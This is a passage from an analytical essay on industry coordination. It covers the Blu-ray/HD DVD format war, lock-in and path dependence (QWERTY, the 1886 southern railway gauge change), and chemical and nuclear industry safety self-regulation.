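A manufacturer that needed both licences in 1999 would have paid $37.50 on a $500 player and $11 on a $100 player, plus whatever Thomson charged. Because the licences had minimum fees, the fees took a larger share of the price as players became cheaper.

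This failure was expensive for manufacturers, but it didn't break the technical agreement. The companies postponed the question of money and so avoided a dispute that could have blocked the merger of the formats. After the merger, no company could gain much by selling an incompatible disc.

### Why the 2005 talks failed

High-definition films needed more space than a DVD offered. Its two would-be successors, Blu-ray and HD DVD, both used a blue laser, which has a shorter wavelength than the DVD's red laser and can read smaller marks. Sony's allies in the Blu-ray group, founded in 2002, included Philips and several companies from the old SD side, among them Matsushita, Hitachi, Pioneer and Thomson. Toshiba developed HD DVD with the electronics company NEC.

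HD DVD stored data 0.6 millimetres below the disc's surface, as DVD did, while Blu-ray stored it 0.1 millimetres below. The shallower depth allowed Blu-ray to hold 25 gigabytes per layer, compared with HD DVD's 15, but made the discs more expensive to manufacture.

The Register's *Blu-ray, HD DVD merger talks scrapped* (2005) reported that in April 2005 Sony suggested putting HD DVD's data structure on Blu-ray's physical disc. Toshiba objected to starting from Blu-ray's 0.1-millimetre design. Toshiba executive Yoshihide Fujii said a merger on that basis was still possible if production and costs reached satisfactory levels, but industry sources in CDRinfo's *Next-gen DVD talks collapse* (2005) said they had not. TV Technology's *DVD talks stall* reported that parts makers and film studios also pressed Toshiba not to give in. Sony was equally unwilling to adopt Toshiba's disc.

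Product launch dates then limited the time left to negotiate. Sony's Ken Kutaragi had already chosen Blu-ray for the PlayStation 3 games console, as GameSpot's *Kutaragi* (2005) noted. According to CDRinfo, Fujii called late August the practical limit for an agreement because Toshiba had to start writing software for players due at the end of the year. The talks ended that month.

### How Blu-ray won

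HD DVD players went on sale in spring 2006, and Blu-ray players followed a few months later. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that it was unclear why anyone would pay $800 or more for either kind of player when a good DVD player cost $30. A year after the HD DVD launch, North American sales of HD DVD players had reached only 100,000.

Both sides tried to attract customers through games consoles and film studios. Sony built a Blu-ray drive into every PlayStation 3, while Microsoft sold an HD DVD drive as an optional extra for its Xbox 360. In August 2007, Paramount and DreamWorks agreed to release films only on HD DVD for 18 months. *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax* (Christ and Slowak, 2009) cites a newspaper report that the two studios received $150 million for dropping Blu-ray.

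Warner Bros. was the largest studio and still released films on both discs. It had announced a hybrid disc with a layer for each format but later dropped it. Christ and Slowak's figures for each studio's share of 2007 home-video spending show how much depended on Warner's choice.

| Warner's choice | Share of studios releasing on HD DVD | Share of studios releasing on Blu-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats | 42.9% | 66.0% |
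| HD DVD only | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| Blu-ray only | 24.1% | 66.0% |

On 4 January 2008, Warner announced that it would support only Blu-ray. Its executives argued that competing formats had confused consumers and might cause the industry to miss its opportunity. The rental company Netflix and the retailer Wal-Mart chose Blu-ray in February. On 19 February, Toshiba said it would stop making HD DVD players, citing "recent major changes in the market" in the press release that Engadget's *Official* (2008) reproduced.

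Christ and Slowak conclude that the studios decided the contest, since both discs could hold a high-definition film and sales followed the studios' announcements. But the studios were presumably watching sales too. By the time Toshiba withdrew, Sony had sold about 10.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles, compared with roughly a million HD DVD players of all kinds. Christ and Slowak caution that not all owners used the console to watch high-definition films and that they lack consistent data. It is therefore unclear from their evidence whether Warner decided the contest or recognised that PlayStation sales had largely settled it already.

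### Why one contest ended in compromise

The companies knew the dangers of a format war both times, so ignorance doesn't explain why they compromised on DVD but not on its successor. In 1995 they remembered the costly contest between Betamax and VHS videotapes, and in 2005 Sony and Toshiba both still said that a single format would be best.

Patents alone don't explain the different outcomes either, because the companies also expected billions in royalties in 1995. But patents may have become a bigger obstacle by 2005. Members of the Blu-ray group reportedly believed they had lost billions on the DVD and feared doing so again. After two rival DVD patent pools, it was also harder to trust that the companies could settle royalties later.

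The Register's explanation was that the discs were physically incompatible, so one side had to abandon its own. But that was also true in 1995, when the two sides agreed on the DVD, which combined Toshiba's disc with Sony's code. In 2005 Sony offered nearly the reverse, its own disc with Toshiba's data structure. A merged design was therefore possible, but Toshiba would have lost its main advantage, cheap production on equipment similar to that used for DVDs. Averaging the two depths would have been worse, since it would have required new equipment and lost some of Blu-ray's capacity.

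The evidence for outside pressure is better. The technology, the patents and the companies' investments changed little between May and September 1995, but IBM's position changed twice, and each time the side it had turned against gave way within weeks. In 2005 no customer had the same influence, because the computer industry had split. Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Apple supported Blu-ray, and Microsoft and Intel announced their support for HD DVD in September. Hewlett-Packard then asked the Blu-ray group to adopt Microsoft's interactive software and to let owners copy films to home servers. The group agreed only to the copying, and in December Hewlett-Packard decided to support both discs, as ABC News' *Timeline* records.

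Sunk investment is harder to separate from outside pressure. In 1995 nobody had sold an MMCD or SD player, but by 2005 Sony had been selling Blu-ray recorders in Japan for two years and had designed a console around the format. These early commitments made concessions more expensive. They also gave computer makers and studios time to take sides, so those companies could no longer act as a united, neutral customer. The two episodes don't provide enough evidence to tell which effect mattered more.

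The 56K modem contest suggests companies can still compromise after they start selling rival products. But a software update could convert many of those modems to the new standard, whereas no update could change the optics in a disc player.

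## Keyboards and railway gauges: how long a standard lasts

People who own a player and a shelf of discs will switch to a better disc only if it is good enough to justify replacing what they have. Standards can therefore outlive the reasons for choosing them. Most typists use a keyboard layout that a Milwaukee printer and the gun maker Remington had worked out by 1873 for a machine with a fault that computers don't have. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, some of which may be accidental. It can lead to lock-in, where no user finds it worthwhile to switch standards alone, even if all would gain from switching together. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often lock-in happens.

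### How a small lead becomes permanent

The best-known model of lock-in is in the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

Suppose each person values their preferred technology at *g* more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds *r* to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead *L*, counted in adopters, is large enough:

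*L* > *g*/*r*.

If *g* is 5 and *r* is 0.5, people follow their own tastes until one technology leads by more than 10 adopters. Before that, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. When the lead reaches 11, the next person chooses the leader regardless of taste. That increases the lead, so everyone afterwards does the same. Reaching a lead of 11 takes 121 adopters (11 squared) on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

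Luck matters much less when one technology is clearly more popular. Let *x* be the number of people who prefer B for each person who prefers A. If a lead of 11 settles the contest, A wins with probability 1/(1 + *x*¹¹). If each earlier adopter adds 2.5 instead of 0.5, a lead of 3 is enough, and the probability becomes 1/(1 + *x*³).

| Adopters who prefer B | Chance that A wins if a lead of 11 settles it | Chance that A wins if a lead of 3 settles it |
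|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 29% | 44% |
| 55% | 10% | 35% |
| 60% | 1% | 23% |

So the less popular technology has a realistic chance only if the two are close or the network effect is very strong.

Arthur also concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo lock-in. In the first example, when A leads by 11, a subsidy of just over 0.5 will persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B. When A leads by 100, the same person would need a subsidy of more than 45. A government that wants to change the outcome cheaply has to act early, when it knows least about which technology will turn out better. Foresight among adopters doesn't necessarily help either, because people may choose a technology only because they expect others to.

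### The case against QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard became the standard example of lock-in through a short article by the economic historian Paul David, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In David's account, the printer Christopher Sholes built a typewriter whose typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see. If two bars jammed, the machine could print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes started from an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Remington's mechanics finished the layout. Among other changes, they moved R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from that row alone.

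At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival manufacturers developed typewriters without typebars, and two of them sold the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home-row letters, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70 percent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists developed in the late 1880s on Remington's machines. Businesses wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the machines that businesses owned, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could change a keyboard's layout cheaply, but trained typists could not easily learn a new one, so adapting the machines to the typists was profitable.

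This explains why one layout took over, but QWERTY could still have been the best one available. To argue that it wasn't, David pointed to a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented with a colleague in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within their first ten days back at full-time work. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "the wrong system".

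### What the typing trials found

Liebowitz and Margolis rejected this conclusion in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The two economists retold their case in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in Reason, and described their search for the Navy report. Several major libraries had no copy, and the economists eventually got one from Dvorak International, an organisation based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. They suspected that most scholars who cited the report had never read it.

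| Trial | Typists | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak; 18 given more training on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75% faster after 83 hours; QWERTY group 28% faster | Groups may not have been comparable; different measures of speed |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak, then compared with 10 matched typists on QWERTY | Over 100 hours to regain old speeds; QWERTY group then improved faster | Small; no beginners |
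| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours | Very small; no QWERTY group |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained on Dvorak | At most 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours | No QWERTY group |

The Navy's researchers measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three people had initially scored zero. Since people improve with practice, averaging raises the starting speed and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone had cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting it would raise that gain from 8 words a minute to perhaps 15, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. Dvorak's keyboard would still be ahead,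 but the report gave too little information about the QWERTY group to show that the keyboard was the reason. Earle Strong, who ran the 1956 trial, reported that the Navy experiment had been conducted by Dvorak himself, who owned the keyboard's patent.

Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers would turn down an investment that repaid itself more than twenty times a year. David had already suggested that an employer who pays for training may lose the typist to another firm. That is a good reason to avoid training that takes years to pay off. But if training paid off in ten days, an employer would profit even from typists who left after a month, so employers' reluctance to pay for it makes the Navy's figure look implausible.

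Strong's trial was better designed, and it addressed a question employers faced, whether to retrain their existing typists. It provides little evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn, since everyone in it already knew QWERTY. Strong's neutrality is also in dispute. An unsigned forum post, *The Dvorak layout is designed to improve*, describes accusations of bias among researchers in this field and mentions a 2013 study by the economist Ricard Torres that found definite advantages for Dvorak.

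Even a real advantage may not justify switching. At Western Electric, typists spent 104 hours retraining to become 2.6 percent faster. A typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing to recover that time, or roughly four years at four hours a day.

Early typing contests suggest that QWERTY had capable rivals, although they measured the typist as much as the keyboard. The popular account mentions only one, held in Cincinnati in July 1888, after which QWERTY triumphed. Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, beat an opponent who hunted for each key on a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests. In August 1888 McGurrin won one in New York with 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up typed 95.2. The same month, Thomas Osborne reportedly reached 126 in Toronto on a Caligraph, which did not use QWERTY.

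Later researchers have mostly disagreed with David. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that "the danger lies more in the minds of theorists". But the participants had not spent years learning one product, so the experiment left out one of David's main causes of lock-in. *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) attributes the layout to deliberate design and business strategy rather than accident.

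The four trials are enough to reject the idea that typists could have made large gains within days. They give weaker support to Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, because none of them randomly assigned beginners to one keyboard or the other.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the disagreement arises because people use one term for different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three of these claims in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

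- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better. Their example is a person who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life.
- **Second degree:** people later regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. ATM's small cells arguably belong here, because fast links later removed the reason for them.
- **Third degree:** people end up with an inferior option even though someone knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it.

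Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable loss. In first-degree path dependence, people lose nothing. In second-degree path dependence, they do worse than they might have with another choice, but nobody had good reason to make that choice at the time. After they learn more, switching may cost more than it is worth.

Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare, because anyone who can see such a loss can make money by preventing it. They illustrate this with a numerical example from Arthur. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopters and gains 1 with every ten people who join, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that, although B would be worth more to anyone arriving after the first thirty or so if the earlier adopters had chosen it. If each technology has an owner, however, B's owner can offer bigger discounts to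 early customers and recover the money from later ones, because a hundred adopters would get a total value of 1,750 from B and only 1,450 from A. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which seems to count an eleventh group of ten.)

Videotape is their main historical evidence. Sony's Betamax had been on sale for two years when RCA began selling VHS recorders in the United States in 1977. VHS recorded for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. A head start and a network effect did not protect Betamax from a product that customers liked better. But this happened before most households had bought either machine.

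The argument about owners applies less well to a standard that nobody owns, such as the distance between two rails. The definition is also difficult to apply, because Liebowitz and Margolis count the expense of organising a switch as a cost of switching. If that expense is too high, they conclude that users have no feasible alternative. This is consistent, but a standard can then go from an unavoidable nuisance to an avoidable loss when someone sets up an organisation that can arrange the change.

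Railway history seems to fall between the two camps. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of a book on track gauges by the economist Douglas Puffert. In Bogart's reading, railway companies lacked perfect foresight but understood how one adoption led to another, and they tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

### How southern railways changed gauge in two days

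The first American railways served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. By the Civil War the country had nine regions with different predominant gauges. Most gradually converted to the eventual standard of 4 feet 8½ inches. By the early 1880s the main exception was the South, where about three quarters of the track had rails 5 feet apart.

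At the border between the two systems, workers lifted each freight car with a steam hoist and swapped its wheel assemblies for ones that fit the other track. The railways had to keep yards full of spare wheels, and cars with mismatched wheels ran slowly and sometimes tipped over on curves. One border railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent $33,355 on this in 1885, about a fifth of its net income, not counting delays or lost business.

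Gross (2020), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, studied how the South escaped its incompatible gauge. In a simplified version of the model, two railways lie on the same line, one at the northern border and one further south. If only the border railway converts, the break in gauge moves down the line. If only the interior railway converts, goods for its towns must cross two breaks. If both convert, the breaks disappear. The numbers below are invented but satisfy the model's conditions, with the border railway's gain listed first.

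| | Interior railway converts | Interior railway waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Border railway converts** | 3, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Border railway waits** | −1, −4 | 0, 0 |

Neither railway wants to convert alone, so both can wait indefinitely. But once each expects the other to convert, both want to go ahead. Unlike Sony and Toshiba, the railways prefer the same outcome, so they need a date and some confidence that both will keep to it.

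The Southern Railway & Steamship Association could supply both. This cartel, founded in 1875 to stop price wars, included nearly all the region's major carriers. It gave each carrier a fixed share of the traffic on competitive routes. Members deposited 20 percent of their revenue in advance, and the association used the money to compensate carriers that received less than their share. It also posted agents at stations, audited members' accounts, and set ruinously low prices on routes where anyone undercut the agreed rate.

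Two major lines outside the cartel, the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, converted on their own in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on the others. The cartel's members decided at their July 1885 convention to change gauge the following year. In February 1886 they met to fix the date and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches. This matched the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection, and was close enough to standard gauge for trains to run on both. The companies spent the following months preparing their track and adjusting some of their locomotives and cars.

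Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Crews moved one rail 3 inches inwards along each line, and by midday on 1 June they had converted 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. Gross puts the total cost at at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. The Cincinnati line spent roughly 1.6 times the yearly cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could recover the money in under two years.

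### Who gained from the new gauge

To measure the effects, Gross used the cartel's freight records for 52 routes between four northern ports and thirteen southern destinations, covering three years before the change and four years after. Steamships had always bypassed the breaks in gauge, so their traffic served as a comparison. Exchanging wheels cost the same over any distance, so it made up a larger share of the total cost on short routes. Gross therefore compared how rail and steamship traffic changed after the switch on shorter and longer routes. This triple-differences design helps to rule out other causes, such as a general boom in rail freight.

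On the shortest routes, of about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by about 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The effect shrank on longer routes and disappeared at 700 to 750 miles. In the shortest quarter of routes, the railways' share rose from 40 to 56 percent. Steamships are an imperfect comparison because some of the railways' new traffic came from them, but a separate analysis of market shares gave similar results.

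Customers gained little. The cartel's rates hardly changed between March 1886 and July 1887, and the few that did change went up. Total shipments did not grow faster on short routes than on long ones. Gross calls this a precisely estimated zero, though the margins of error allow a difference of about a fifth between the shortest quarter of routes and the longest. Investors apparently expected the railways to keep the savings. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which crossed the border between the two gauges, had risen 17 percentage points more than the general movement of railway shares would predict. Shares in railways in the interior showed no such gain.

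In Gross's account, the cartel gave the railways a place to plan the conversion, and its price-fixing made the investment worthwhile. If two rival lines serve the same city and compete fiercely on price, they have to pass the savings on to customers, so neither can recover the cost of converting. The model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that the rivals' services are identical. Railways in other regions had already converted without this cartel, and Gross accepts that the South might have followed eventually, perhaps later or in stages. The cartel dissolved by 1897, after Congress had outlawed such agreements under competition law.

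The same members were much worse at agreeing on prices. Rate changes needed unanimity, and the rate committee almost always deadlocked. A rate cut would have hurt the steamship companies and done little for the interior railways. But every railway on the line stood to gain from a common gauge once the others had adopted it.

### Four tests for lock-in

These cases suggest checking four things before calling any standard locked in, whether for railways or AI systems: the size of the installed base, the cost to one adopter of switching alone, the cost of everyone switching together, and whether anyone can organise the switch.

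| | QWERTY in the 1950s | Southern gauge in 1885 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base | Most typists and their machines | About 14,700 miles of incompatible track |
| Switching alone | About 100 hours of retraining for an uncertain gain | A loss for most railways |
| Switching together | Nearly the same 100 hours | A gain, because the breaks disappear |
| Possible organiser | Large employers, with little reason to act | The cartel |

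A standard is locked in when a user would lose by switching alone but everyone would gain by switching together. If one user can gain by switching alone, as the Illinois Central apparently did, the old standard will lose users without any coordination. If everyone would lose even by switching together, the standard survives because replacing it isn't worthwhile. A large installed base does not prove lock-in. The South had thousands of miles of track in the wrong gauge and converted nearly all of it in two days, because moving a rail was cheap.

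By this test, QWERTY is a poor example. If every typist had changed keyboards on the same day, each would still have had to retrain. Switching together would have made it easier to find a job with the right machine, but Liebowitz and Margolis report that converting a typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s. Personal habit is the main reason the keyboard has lasted. The southern gauge is a much better example, and it lasted until an existing organisation took up the problem.

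A safety standard creates little lock-in by itself, since a firm can gain by dropping it. More lock-in can come from what people build around the standard, such as trained inspectors, reporting forms, and contracts or laws that cite a particular document. These can keep the document in use for years without making anyone follow it carefully.

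## Safety codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. After each accident, American companies in the same industry wrote their own safety code, partly because they expected to suffer for one another's mistakes. The chemical companies let each member judge its own progress, while the nuclear operators inspected and graded one another, and a bad grade cost an operator money.

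### What the chemical companies promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, adopted its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls also suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Responsible Care required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, running plants safely, preparing for emergencies and dealing with suppliers and customers.

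The codes specified what companies had to do but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outside check was required. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. Instead it had begun to contact slow members and offer help, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other.

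### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill requires emergency action. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

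Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, as one would expect of companies with a lot of reputation to lose. They also polluted more than similar firms when the programme began. A company with a poor record had good reason to join, because it could learn from cleaner members and point to its membership if something went wrong.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warned against concluding that the code had made members worse, though they were more confident that it had not made them better.

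Perhaps the companies that joined would have found it harder to reduce pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem by using characteristics of a company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. Joining also brings Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme. Nothing else has changed in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there is more likely to result from membership. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from New Jersey to Louisiana. If it did, the comparison would probably make the programme look more effective than it was.

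Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that, across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so joining offset nearly four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier version of their paper, pollution per employee did not change on average in most tests and rose by 7 to 9 percent in a few. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that researchers also disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general. But neither team found that Responsible Care had reduced its members' emissions.

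### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. They counted only accidents that killed someone or hospitalised at least three people.

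The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report a higher raw accident rate at member plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at non-member plants (1.12). But members' plants differed in size and hazard, so the economists estimated how many accidents the same plants would have had outside the programme. Their model predicts 4.31 per 100 plants without membership and 1.32 with it.

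That first figure seems high, at nearly four times the actual rate for non-members, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this implies a cut of roughly 30 percent from the rate they would otherwise have had. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, although matching cannot correct for differences that the data don't record.

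The two economists attribute the contrast to how much each improvement benefited the company. An accident can stop production, injure staff and raise insurance and legal costs. Some precautions are cheap, such as fitting guards to machines or getting senior managers' attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company could spend a lot and get little back.

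In the safety game in the first section, a firm paid 2 for a measure that was worth only 1.5 to it. If the measure also saved the firm 1 in insurance and lost production, the firm would adopt it whatever its rivals did. Responsible Care's accident rules seem to have been closer to this case than its pollution rules.

This explains why pollution might not fall, but not why it would rise. King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen". If clean and dirty companies display the same logo, regulators and campaigners find it harder to tell them apart, so dirty companies face less pressure. That fits the 15.9 percent increase, but neither study observed managers cutting their efforts for this reason.

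### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to this research by saying that the programme had changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a statement that a "modernized management system" and a compulsory security programme, which outsiders would verify, had replaced the codes. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that from 2005 every participant had to have its compliance independently certified.

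A member could therefore no longer be the only judge of its own progress. The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cover the older arrangement, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without outside certification. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks whether a company has the right procedures and follows them. A company could pass without reducing its emissions, unless the procedures include a target it has to meet.

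### What the code did for the industry's reputation

Responsible Care may have given the companies what they wanted even if it did not reduce pollution. Dow's Dave Buzelli recalled learning from Bhopal that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer if another company had an accident. Economists sometimes describe a shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery, because any firm can damage it and all of them bear the loss.

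Barnett and King measured this loss with share prices in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They took 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked other companies' shares over the five days after each one. They then calculated the average effect of an accident on companies in the same branch of the industry.

| Period | Fall in other companies' share prices |
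|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Something other than the code could have calmed investors after 1989. Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal was fading and found no clear sign that it was. They also found that the protection depended on whether the accident happened at a member company. After 1989, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry, and non-members benefited as much as members.

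Barnett and King think openness was the main reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped each other respond quickly after an accident, so outsiders were less likely to treat one explosion as evidence about every plant. This openness also helps the public, especially people who live near a plant, but it protects the industry even if emissions stay the same. King and Lenox make a similar point when they note that fishermen cannot save a fishery by improving its image, whereas a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by changing how people see it. The companies' shared interest in looking safe therefore only partly matched the public's interest in safety.

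### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The nuclear industry had the same fear. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) quotes an industry leader who realised after Three Mile Island that an event at any American nuclear plant could affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with the same leader as its first chairman.

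The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. U.S. utilities then numbered 26 and ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report. They watched the plant's operators handle emergencies in a simulator and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes.

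INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 40 to 50 percent got a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, in front of all the conference guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

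Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

The grades also affected insurance costs. Owners of nuclear plants insure against damage to their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly. Its staff could look at the grades, and it charged lower premiums for sites with good ones. No utility had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling the utility's cover.

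Much of this system remains in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which contains a section by INPO, describes reviews about every two years and the same five grades. The insurer now receives copies of the evaluation reports. But since 2021, every second review has been a site visit by a basic team of only four people, with more added if the plant's record is worrying. If a member company persistently ignores INPO, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership.

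### The regulator behind INPO

INPO cannot order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent more inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant.

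Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which a panel assembled by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, this persuaded the rest of the industry that INPO had real power.

INPO has also acted without a government order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. Those companies knew, though, that INPO could take its concerns to the NRC.

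### Did the shared threat make the difference?

The industries' codes differed in several ways at once.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms | Every nuclear utility, 26 in 2010 |
| Who checked | The company itself | INPO staff and employees of other utilities |
| Consequences of poor performance | Offers of help, pressure from other executives | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC |

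Both industries feared sharing the blame for another company's accident, so that fear cannot explain the whole difference between them. It may have been stronger among nuclear operators, since Three Mile Island helped to stop the construction of new American reactors for decades, while customers kept buying chemicals after Bhopal. Nobody seems to have measured the two threats on the same scale.

But fear did matter. Before 1979, the nuclear industry already had few companies, little competition and a federal regulator, yet Rees found that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". These conditions did not make the operators cooperate until an accident frightened them.

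The small number of nuclear firms probably made it easier to keep cooperating, because a group of 26 chief executives all know which of them has a bad plant. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had several times as many members, and well over a thousand chemical firms benefited from it without joining.

Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear utilities, so an operator could usually share a safety lesson without helping a rival take its customers. According to the 2026 report, utilities now compete in some places but still share operating experience, while keeping power-market data private. INPO is not a neutral source on this, but the reviews have at least continued.

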